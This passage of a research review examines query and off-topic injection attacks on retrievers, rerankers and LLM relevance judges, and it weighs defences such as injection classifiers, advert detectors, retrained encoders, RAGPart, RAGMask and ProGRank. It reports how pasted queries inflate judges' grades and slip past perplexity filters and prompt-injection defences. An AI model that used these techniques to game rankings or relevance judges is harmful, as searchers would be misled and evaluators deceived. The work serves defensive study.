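Tamber and Lin write that the success rates "arguably remain high". For random sentences, that depends on the measure. The new instruction rules out only a score of 3, so a judge could follow it perfectly and still give nearly every passage a 2. Only the 9.8% and 11.1% that still got a 3 are failures. For hateful sentences, the prompt specifies a score of 0, so the 16.9% and 17.3% that got at least a 2 are also failures.

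The stricter prompt also made GPT-4o agree less with human assessors. The increase of 0.074 on the 2019 queries is equivalent to being one grade further off on about one passage in 14, and the increase on the 2020 queries is equivalent to about one in ten. Tamber and Lin say the cases behind this need more study. Perhaps real web passages often contain stray text, such as menus or adverts, that human assessors overlook when the answer is clear. If so, part of the measured drop in agreement is a difference in strictness, and the human grades aren't necessarily better.

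### Small judges and other languages

A company that needs millions of grades may prefer a small, cheap model. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*. They took passages that both human assessors and the model had graded as non-relevant, and added one sentence to the start of each. They tried the query itself, a sentence that contains the query's content words but gives no useful information, and a sentence that answers the query without using those words.

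| Sentence in front | Example for the query "do goldfish grow" | Typical grades |
|---|---|---|
| The query | The query, unchanged | Mostly 3 from Gemma-3-4B; Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were fairly resistant |
| Content words only | A remark that "goldfish" and "grow" illustrate word grouping | Higher grades from some models; mostly 0 from Qwen |
| An answer in other words | A statement that these orange cyprinids keep getting bigger | Mostly 1 or 2, rarely 3 |

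The last row reverses off-topic injection by adding an answer to unrelated text. The resulting passage fits grade 2, so most of the models came close to the right grade. But Gemma graded a bare question higher than an actual answer. Yu, Li and colleagues conclude that a full query can override a model's judgment "in most cases". That is too strong, because two of their four models largely resisted.

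They also found that a model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its chosen grade, does not reveal its errors on ordinary passages. On the 2019 queries, Gemma's average confidence was 0.987 when it correctly called a passage relevant and 0.989 when it wrongly called one relevant. Discarding low-confidence grades would therefore remove few of the errors.

In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) injected queries in eight languages (Arabic, English, Hebrew, Irish, Russian, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese) into passages from the 2022 TREC test. Two larger open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, judged the passages. The researchers measured the false-positive rate, which is how often a judge rated a passage as more relevant than human assessors did.

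Every language raised this rate, so a judge that can match a query with text in another language can evidently be misled by that text too. For GPT-OSS-20B, the rate rose from 22% without injection to between 25% and 31%, and for Qwen3-32B from 26% to between 30% and 38%. (The paper elsewhere gives the rates without injection as 19% and 23%, so the true increases may be slightly larger.) English had the strongest effect on Qwen3-32B, but Vietnamese, Thai, Russian and Arabic all raised GPT-OSS-20B's rate more than English did.

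Vo and colleagues also found that existing defenses against prompt injection don't reliably protect judges from injected queries. Those defenses look for instructions to the model, and a search query contains none.

### Does reasoning help?

Many current models can reason, meaning they write out intermediate steps before answering. Tamber and Lin didn't test such judges but suggest them for future work. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B can both reason, but Vo and colleagues don't compare their grades with and without reasoning.

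The closest comparison uses ordinary passages. In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, Benescu and de Jong (2026) had GPT-5.1 grade the passages for the 2019 TREC queries. Human assessors gave an average grade of 0.79, while GPT-5.1 gave 1.03 without reasoning and 1.23 with it. Reasoning also doubled the number of passages that the model graded 3 and the human assessor graded 0.

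With reasoning, there were 94 such passages, and Benescu and de Jong attribute 89 of them to human error. Some of their examples are convincing. One passage with a human grade of 0 explains that a McDouble has one slice of cheese instead of two, which does answer a question about how it differs from a double cheeseburger.

Others are doubtful. For the query "example of monotonic function", GPT-5.1 gave a 3 to a passage about a share that grew "steadily and monotonically" from one election to the next. Benescu and de Jong count this as a human error, but the passage is hardly dedicated to the query, and the grade may be due largely to one unusual word. So the higher grades probably reflect both better understanding and more leniency, and we can't infer from them how GPT-5.1 would grade an injected passage.

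Research on LLM judges outside search is mildly encouraging. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) introduced possible sources of bias and found that reasoning models kept the same verdict in about 91% of cases, compared with about 85% for models that didn't reason.

Some newer models can also recognize crude manipulation when told to look for it. In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) used an AI tool to rewrite shop listings in 14 manipulative ways, including repeating product keywords. Five models, told to flag and demote manipulative listings, then ranked each rewritten listing among nine others. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged most of the attacks, and across all five models, attacks flagged more often tended to do worse in the ranking. A single pasted query would be much less conspicuous, and ordinary grading prompts don't include instructions to look for manipulation.

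### What biased grades do to rankers

Suppose a judge gives a 3 to the van advert with the cat question pasted in. Training a ranker on that grade treats the advert as a correct passage and raises the advert's score for the query. With enough such examples, the ranker would learn to treat a pasted question as evidence that the passage answers it. Alaofi and colleagues warn of this risk but didn't train a ranker to measure it.

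Even correct grades may not train a ranker to penalize off-topic injection. Training data often reduces the four grades to relevant or not relevant, and both 2 and 3 count as relevant. The cat passage with the van sentence is then labeled relevant whether it is graded 2 or 3, so the label doesn't train the ranker to place the clean version higher. Human grades have the same limitation.

LLM grades can still improve a ranker overall. Apple's judge was a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on human grades. When Christakopoulou and colleagues added its labels to the ranker's training data, the share of searches that led to a download rose by 0.24% in a worldwide test, which they consider substantial for a mature system. The gains were largest for rare searches, which have too few clicks and downloads to learn from, so user behavior would also do the least to correct an inflated grade there.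 The researchers didn't test manipulated listings.

Biased grades can also distort the comparison of search systems. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) describes a system that a team entered in the 2024 TREC track specifically to exploit automatic grading. The system pooled results from 15 rankers and ordered them using GPT-4o's judgments. It ranked fifth under UMBRELA's automatic grades and 28th under human grades.

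They then simulated what would happen if every participant reranked its results with UMBRELA's grades. They measured agreement between human and automatic evaluation with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Among the top 60 systems, tau fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and among the top five it was −0.40. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human grades. The comparison uses human grades for only 27 queries, so the result for the top five in particular could be partly due to chance.

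Reranking with UMBRELA's grades also consistently improved the systems' results when human assessors judged them. UMBRELA was a good ranker, but it could no longer measure how good the reranked systems were, because their rankings were based on its own grades. Clarke and Dietz didn't inject any text, but the same circularity would hide injection. If a ranker and a judge both miss an advert in a good passage, the ranker gets full credit for placing that passage first, and its developers won't find the problem through the evaluation.

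The risk is smaller when a judge only screens passages for human assessors. In one setup at the 2024 track, UMBRELA removed the passages it graded non-relevant, and assessors saw only the rest. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* estimates that this saved about 40% of the work. A passage that gets past the judge because of a pasted query still goes to a person, who can reject it. Screening also relies on the judge's non-relevant grades, which are more dependable than its relevant ones. In the tests by Alaofi and colleagues, GPT-4 with the basic prompt was right 92% of the time when it graded a passage non-relevant, but only 56% of the time when it graded one relevant.

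## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A classifier trained on plain insertions catches nearly all of them in familiar kinds of text, but when injected passages are rare, nearly everything it flags is clean. Retraining a retriever or changing how it scores documents stops most query injection but usually makes ordinary searches worse. Several newer defences for retrieval-augmented generation have strong published results, though mostly against optimized attacks.

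| Defence | When it acts | Tested on plain query injection | Tested on off-topic injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Before indexing | Yes | Yes |
| Detector of promotional text | Before indexing, then as part of the score | No | Yes |
| Retrained dual encoder | When encoding documents and queries | Yes | Yes |
| RAGPart and RAGMask | During retrieval | Yes | No |
| ProGRank | After retrieval | No, only optimized attacks | No |
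| Chunking and reranking | Before and after retrieval | No, only attacks that plant false answers | No |

### Classifiers that look for injected text

Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers to recognize injected passages. Both are built on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. They take only the passage as input, not a query, so a search engine could run them once per document, before indexing.

Both classifiers were trained on examples built from MS MARCO. Some were random or scrambled passages with the query or its keywords inserted one to three times, and others were relevant passages with unrelated sentences added. The classifiers differed only in whether those added sentences were ordinary ones from MS MARCO or hateful ones from ToxiGen.

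Each cell in the table gives two error rates in percent, the first for the classifier trained with ordinary sentences and the second for the one trained with hateful sentences. The off-topic column uses ordinary sentences for both.

| Collection | Clean passages flagged | Query injections missed | Off-topic injections missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, TREC 2019 | 1.2 / 0.7 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 26.3 |
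| CLIMATE-FEVER | 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 10.2 | 0.7 / 18.2 |
| FiQA | 3.2 / 12.6 | 0.6 / 3.0 | 0.8 / 12.9 |
| NFCorpus | 1.3 / 1.1 | 2.2 / 4.6 | 1.0 / 13.7 |
| SciFact | 1.0 / 1.5 | 0.3 / 11.6 | 0.8 / 12.2 |
| TREC-COVID | 1.4 / 1.2 | 0.2 / 1.0 | 8.9 / 23.7 |

The classifier trained with ordinary sentences missed at most 2.2% of query injections. The other classifier missed more than 10% on CLIMATE-FEVER and SciFact, even though both were trained on the same kind of query-injection examples. Queries in those two collections are claims, which blend into a passage more easily than questions do. Training with ordinary sentences may have taught the first classifier to detect any sentence that doesn't fit its surroundings, including a pasted claim. That is a guess, but the results show that a classifier's success on one kind of injection can depend on its training examples of another.

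The test favors the classifiers because it used the same types of injection as their training data. Tamber and Lin cite earlier research in which classifiers worked only on the manipulations they had been trained to detect.

### The base-rate problem

Even a low false-alarm rate causes trouble in a large collection. The classifier trained with ordinary sentences flags 1.16% of MS MARCO's 8,841,823 passages, or about 102,600. Suppose that attackers have added 1,000 injected passages and the classifier catches every one. The share of flagged passages that are really injected is then

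$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000+102{,}600}\approx 0.0097$$

or just under 1%. For half of the flagged passages to be injected, attackers would have to add about 102,600 of them. The web spam filter that Ntoulas and colleagues built had a similar false-alarm rate, yet most of the pages it flagged were spam, because spam was far more common in their sample.

Some of the false alarms are understandable. In the January 2025 version of their paper, Tamber and Lin report that some passages in the collections combine unrelated sentences, possibly because software extracted the text from web pages with complex layouts. The classifier correctly detects mixed text, but nobody injected it, and the passage may still hold a good answer. On FiQA, the classifier trained on hateful sentences flagged nearly 13% of the collection, which they suspect was due to swearing and informal language.

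The harm from false alarms depends on what the operator does with flagged passages. Deleting 1.16% of a collection does little harm when many passages answer the same question, but more when only one does. Checking 102,600 passages by hand to find 1,000 would be expensive. An operator could instead run the classifier only on the ten passages about to be shown for each search. If the false-alarm rate is the same for those passages, the classifier would flag a clean one about once in every nine searches.

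### Why filters for unnatural text miss plain insertions

Another approach is to look for text that no person would write. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text's words hard to predict:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w<sub>n</sub>* are the tokens of the text. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to compare the perplexity of clean documents with that of irrelevant documents containing added text. The added text was either the plain query or a string tuned with HotFlip, which uses a retriever's gradients to choose tokens.

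| Document | Perplexity, Natural Questions | Perplexity, FiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 143 | 143 |
| With the plain query | 119 | 100 |
| With a tuned string (range over four retrievers) | 113 to 5,726 | 86 to 466 |

A filter that removes high-perplexity text would catch many of the tuned strings. But documents with a pasted query had lower perplexity, on average, than clean ones, so a threshold strict enough to remove a typical injected document would also remove a typical clean one.

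This isn't surprising, because a search query is usually normal language, and so is an advert for vans. Only the combination is odd, and a few words at the join hardly change an average over the whole passage. Off-topic injection of a well-written sentence should be hard to detect by perplexity for the same reason, though the researchers didn't test it. Repeating the query probably lowers perplexity further, because a language model can easily predict the second copy from the first.

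They also had Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model, paraphrase each document before retrieval. This worked well against tuned strings, whose effect depends on exact tokens, but failed against the plain query, which keeps its meaning when reworded.

### Detecting adverts in small windows

Parry and colleagues built a detector for off-topic injection of promotional text. They trained RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, on short pieces of text labeled as propaganda or not. The training data did not include the adverts the detector later had to find.

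They compared giving the detector the whole passage with moving a window along the passage and having the detector judge one short piece at a time. In the results below, the advert comes right after the sentence most similar to the query. Half of the test passages contain an advert, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Advert | Accuracy, whole passage | Accuracy, windows | Adverts found, whole passage | Adverts found, windows |
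|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.55 | 0.94 | 14% | 96% |
| By Llama 2 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 20% | 45% |
| By GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 23% | 49% |

Parry and colleagues attribute the benefit of windows to attention bleed-through, since a short window contains less of the relevant text that can influence how the model processes the advert. Another, simpler explanation is that an advert is a small part of a passage but can fill most of a window, which then resembles the short pieces the detector learned from.

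With windows, the detector found nearly all the fixed adverts but only about half of those that GPT-3.5 had written to fit the passage. Parry and colleagues' figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 8% of clean passages, twice the rate when it scored whole passages. At that rate, it would flag about 700,000 clean passages in MS MARCO. Parry and colleagues consider false alarms a minor problem because the detector's precision was high, but they measured that precision on a test in which half the passages had an advert.

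They don't use the detector to delete anything, which makes its errors less costly. Instead, they mix its output with the relevance score:

$$S(q,d)=\alpha\,S_{\text{rank}}(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\,S_{\text{clean}}(d)$$

*S*<sub>rank</sub> is the ranking model's score, *S*<sub>clean</sub> is the estimated probability that the text is free of promotion, and *α* sets the balance. The paper's formula for *S*<sub>clean</sub> uses the cleanest window in the document. As written, it would miss an advert whenever another window was clean, so the intended window is presumably the least clean one.

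To test the mixed score, Parry and colleagues added an altered copy of each of the 100 candidates, giving every query 200. With GPT-3.5's adverts at the end of the passages, mixing in the detector's score raised monoT5's NDCG@10 from 0.506 to 0.606 and Contriever's from 0.471 to 0.567. For monoT5, the mean reciprocal rank of altered passages fell from 0.406 to 0.134, while that of ordinary relevant results fell from 0.815 to 0.780, a difference that was not statistically significant.

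These gains are probably overstated. The researchers picked the value of *α* that gave the best NDCG@10, then used the same measure to judge the results. Every altered passage also had an unaltered copy among the candidates, so demoting the altered one never removed the only good answer. In a real collection, the best explanation of how long cats sleep may exist only on a page that also advertises vans.

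### Retraining the retriever

An obvious remedy is to add injected passages to the training data, which ordinarily contain hardly any. Tamber and Lin did this with BGE-base in the January 2025 version of their paper, but the December version omits the experiment.

They added two groups of wrong passages to the usual training objective for dual encoders, known as a contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{\langle q_i,p_i\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\langle q_i,p_j\rangle/\tau}+\sum_{j}e^{\langle q_i,x_j\rangle/\tau'}+\sum_{j}e^{\langle q_i,y_j\rangle/\tau'}}$$

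Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of a query and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of its relevant passage. *x<sub>j</sub>* is relevant passage *j* after off-topic injection, and *y<sub>j</sub>* is a random or scrambled passage with query *j* or its keywords inserted. Angle brackets denote the similarity of two vectors, and each sum covers the *n* examples in a training batch. The loss falls when the injected passages become less similar to the query.

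The temperatures *τ* and *τ′* control how strongly similar passages count. Tamber and Lin set *τ* to 0.01 and tried 0.01 and 0.011 for *τ′*. For an injected passage with a similarity of 0.8, raising *τ′* from 0.01 to 0.011 makes the term in the denominator about 1,400 times smaller.

As a control, they also trained BGE-base further on MS MARCO with the usual loss and no injected examples. The table compares the models, with *τ′* = 0.01 for the defended one. R@1 is averaged over all tested positions, numbers of copies and types of starting passage.

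| Collection | Query injection R@1, original | R@1, defended | NDCG@10, original | NDCG@10, control | NDCG@10, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, TREC 2019 | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.702 | 0.709 | 0.709 |
| MS MARCO, TREC 2020 | 6.4% | 0.0% | 0.677 | 0.692 | 0.679 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 62.6% | 4.6% | 0.312 | 0.236 | 0.169 |
| FiQA | 43.4% | 0.9% | 0.406 | 0.396 | 0.258 |
| NFCorpus | 30.9% | 3.9% | 0.373 | 0.372 | 0.328 |
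| SciFact | 62.7% | 4.7% | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.638 |
| TREC-COVID | 39.2% | 0.1% | 0.781 | 0.753 | 0.696 |

The defence worked well against query injection. On SciFact, it cut the share of injected passages that ranked first from 62.7% to 4.7%. But it also lowered ranking quality, from 0.741 to 0.638 on SciFact and by more than a third on FiQA, from 0.406 to 0.258.

The control, which was trained further on MS MARCO without the injected examples, shows how much of this loss came from those examples. On SciFact, the control's ranking improved slightly, so the defence accounts for the whole loss. On FiQA, the defence accounts for 0.138 of the 0.148 points lost. On CLIMATE-FEVER, the control also lost 0.076 of the 0.143 points, so a little over half of the loss came from the further training itself.

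On the MS MARCO queries, the defended model performed about as well as the original. A developer who tested only on the kind of data used for training would conclude that the defence had not made the model worse.

Tamber and Lin report the control's ranking quality but not how often injections succeeded against it, so we can't tell whether some of the protection came from the extra training.

Raising *τ′* to 0.011 recovered some of the lost retrieval quality but removed some of the protection. On SciFact, NDCG@10 rose to 0.691 and R@1 for query injection rose to 20.3%. On FiQA, NDCG@10 was 0.308 and R@1 was 7.0%.

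How training treats off-topic injection may explain some of the damage. The loss function counts a relevant passage with a stray sentence as a wrong answer, although the passage still answers the query and could deserve a grade of 2. After training, such passages reached the top five on SciFact in 15.1% of cases, down from 94.8%. If many real passages in these collections contain stray text, the model has learned to demote good answers. Training a model on query injection alone would have tested this explanation, but Tamber and Lin didn't do so.

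The results of training with hateful sentences are consistent with this explanation. This training kept NDCG@10 on SciFact at 0.713 while reducing R@1 for query injection to 9.1%. The share of hateful additions in the top five fell from 96.6% to 4.8%, while the share for ordinary additions was 30.4%. This is arguably the better balance for a search engine, which has good reason to demote hate speech wherever it appears. On FiQA, though, quality still fell to 0.266.

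LLM judges face a similar trade-off, since the stricter prompt for GPT-4o reduced undeserved top grades but also agreement with human assessors.

### RAGPart and RAGMask

Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two defences that change how a retriever scores documents without changing its weights. Both target text added to make an irrelevant document retrievable. One of the four attacks they tested used the plain query as the added text.

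RAGPart splits each document into *N* fragments, encodes each fragment separately, and averages the vectors of every combination of *k* fragments. With *N* = 5 and *k* = 3, each document gets ten vectors. The system then runs ten searches, one for each combination, and keeps the documents that appear in the most result lists.

Suppose the cat question sits in one fragment of the van advert. Four of the ten combinations leave that fragment out, so the question doesn't help the advert in those searches. In the other six, it affects only one of three vectors. But a passage about cats can rank well in all ten.

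Encoding the fragments separately is essential. When the researchers joined the text of three fragments before encoding it, the attack's success against Contriever on FiQA fell only from 85% to 67%. With RAGPart, which encodes them separately, it fell to 1%. In their mathematical analysis, the researchers assume that a combination is compromised only if it contains at least two poisoned fragments. If two of the five fragments are poisoned, only three of the ten combinations contain both, too few to win the vote.

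RAGMask works on the retrieved candidates. It hides a few neighboring tokens at a time and recomputes the document's similarity to the query. It discards the hidden tokens *m* if

$$\text{sim}(q,d)-\text{sim}(q,d\setminus m)\ge\delta$$

where *d* \ *m* is the document without those tokens and *δ* is a threshold. It then ranks the candidates again using what remains. Hiding "How long do cats sleep" sharply lowers the van advert's score, so RAGMask removes the question and the advert falls. The weakness is that hiding "sleep twelve to sixteen hours" may also lower the score of a real answer.

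To test query injection, the researchers added each of 512 queries to three random documents. The table gives averages for four dual encoders. A search counts as successful if it returns at least one relevant document, and an attack counts as successful if the search returns at least one injected document.

| Defence | Natural Questions, successful searches | Natural Questions, successful attacks | FiQA, successful searches | FiQA, successful attacks |
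|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 70.5% | 58.5% | 63.3% |
| RAGPart (three of five fragments) | 49.3% | 1.3% | 39.0% | 0.5% |
| RAGMask | 60.8% | 6.3% | 43.8% | 3.3% |

RAGPart and RAGMask both stopped nearly all the attacks, but they also made ordinary searches less successful, by more than the paper's description of "minimal" suggests. RAGPart reduced successful searches by a third on both Natural Questions and FiQA. The drop was larger for ANCE on Natural Questions, where the success rate fell from 55% to 18%. RAGMask reduced successful searches by about a fifth on Natural Questions and a quarter on FiQA.

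RAGMask's figures for ordinary searches come from hiding one token at a time, while its figures for attacks come from hiding ten. This difference probably matters little, since varying the number from 10 to 25 hardly changed ordinary retrieval in a separate test on FiQA. The threshold, *δ*, matters much more. With *δ* = 0.01, ordinary success fell from 74% to 66%, while attacks by a language model trained to blend the query into the document succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 95% without a defence. With *δ* = 0.1, ordinary success stayed at 74%, but 49% of the attacks succeeded.

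RAGPart's loss may come from taking sentences out of context. Five fragments of an average MS MARCO passage would have only about 12 words each. On FiQA, finer splitting reduced success with combinations of three from 60% with five fragments to 26% with 20.

RAGPart and RAGMask also differ in the computing they need. RAGPart does most of its extra work before any query arrives, but it has to store and search ten vectors per document instead of one. RAGMask has to encode many altered copies of the candidate documents for every query. Hiding ten tokens at a time in 20 candidates of 60 tokens each requires 120 extra encodings.

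Neither defence is designed for off-topic injection. RAGMask removes text that raises a document's score, but an advert attached to a good passage usually lowers the score slightly, so RAGMask would leave it in place. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither defence can stop a false answer that is already close to the query, such as a statement that Mount Everest is in Spain. Such a statement is still about the question, which is what a retriever measures.

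### ProGRank

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, look for documents whose high scores are fragile. Their method randomly disturbs the retriever and the passage about 20 times, for instance by dropping tokens. Each time, it calculates a gradient *g<sub>r</sub>*, which describes how the similarity score would respond to small changes in one part of the network. It then measures how well the gradients agree:

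$$\text{Rep}=\frac{\left\|\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}g_r\right\|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\|g_r\|^2}}$$

*R* is the number of runs. The result is 1 if all the gradients are identical and close to 0 if they cancel out. ProGRank lowers the scores of documents whose gradients agree poorly or are sometimes far from the average. The penalty is larger for documents that initially scored high.

The tests cover three attacks that use strings tuned by gradients. A language model judged that the undefended system gave the attacker's answer in 76% to 91% of cases, depending on the collection. With ProGRank, this rate fell to zero on all three collections, but the system's answers contained the correct answer, without the attacker's, in only 38% to 45% of cases.

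Some of the malicious texts included the query, but always with tuned strings and a false answer, so the experiments don't show whether ProGRank would detect a plain query in an advert for vans. It might, since the advert's score would depend on a few words. But the method is meant for optimized text, and a natural question may give stable gradients.

ProGRank had a mixed effect on ordinary answers. Word overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.440 to 0.304 on HotpotQA, while exact matches on Natural Questions rose from 0.175 to 0.225. The full system took 4.7 seconds per query, compared with 118 seconds for the slowest rival defence. Each query came with only 50 clean passages, so the tests don't show how ProGRank would perform on a full collection.

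### Chunking and reranking

Many systems already split long documents into chunks and rerank the retrieved chunks, and both steps can hinder an attack. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that with a chunk size of 128, the best chunk of a typical malicious document kept only about 30% to 34% of the whole document's similarity to the query. They tested three attacks designed to plant false answers, so the result isn't evidence about plain insertion.

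Chunking could even help an attacker who pastes the query into a document. The whole query usually fits into one chunk, with less unrelated text around it than in the full document, and dual encoders are easier to fool when the surrounding text is short. Reranking also offers little protection, because one copy of the query often fooled the cross-encoders that Tamber and Lin tested. Combining BM25 with a dual encoder helps only if the injection fails against one of them.

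Chunking is more likely to work against off-topic injection, because it may put the advert and the relevant text into different chunks. The advert would then have to rank on its own, and plain unrelated text almost never does. This works only if a chunk boundary falls between the advert and the relevant text. The cat passage and its van sentence are so short that they would normally be in the same chunk.
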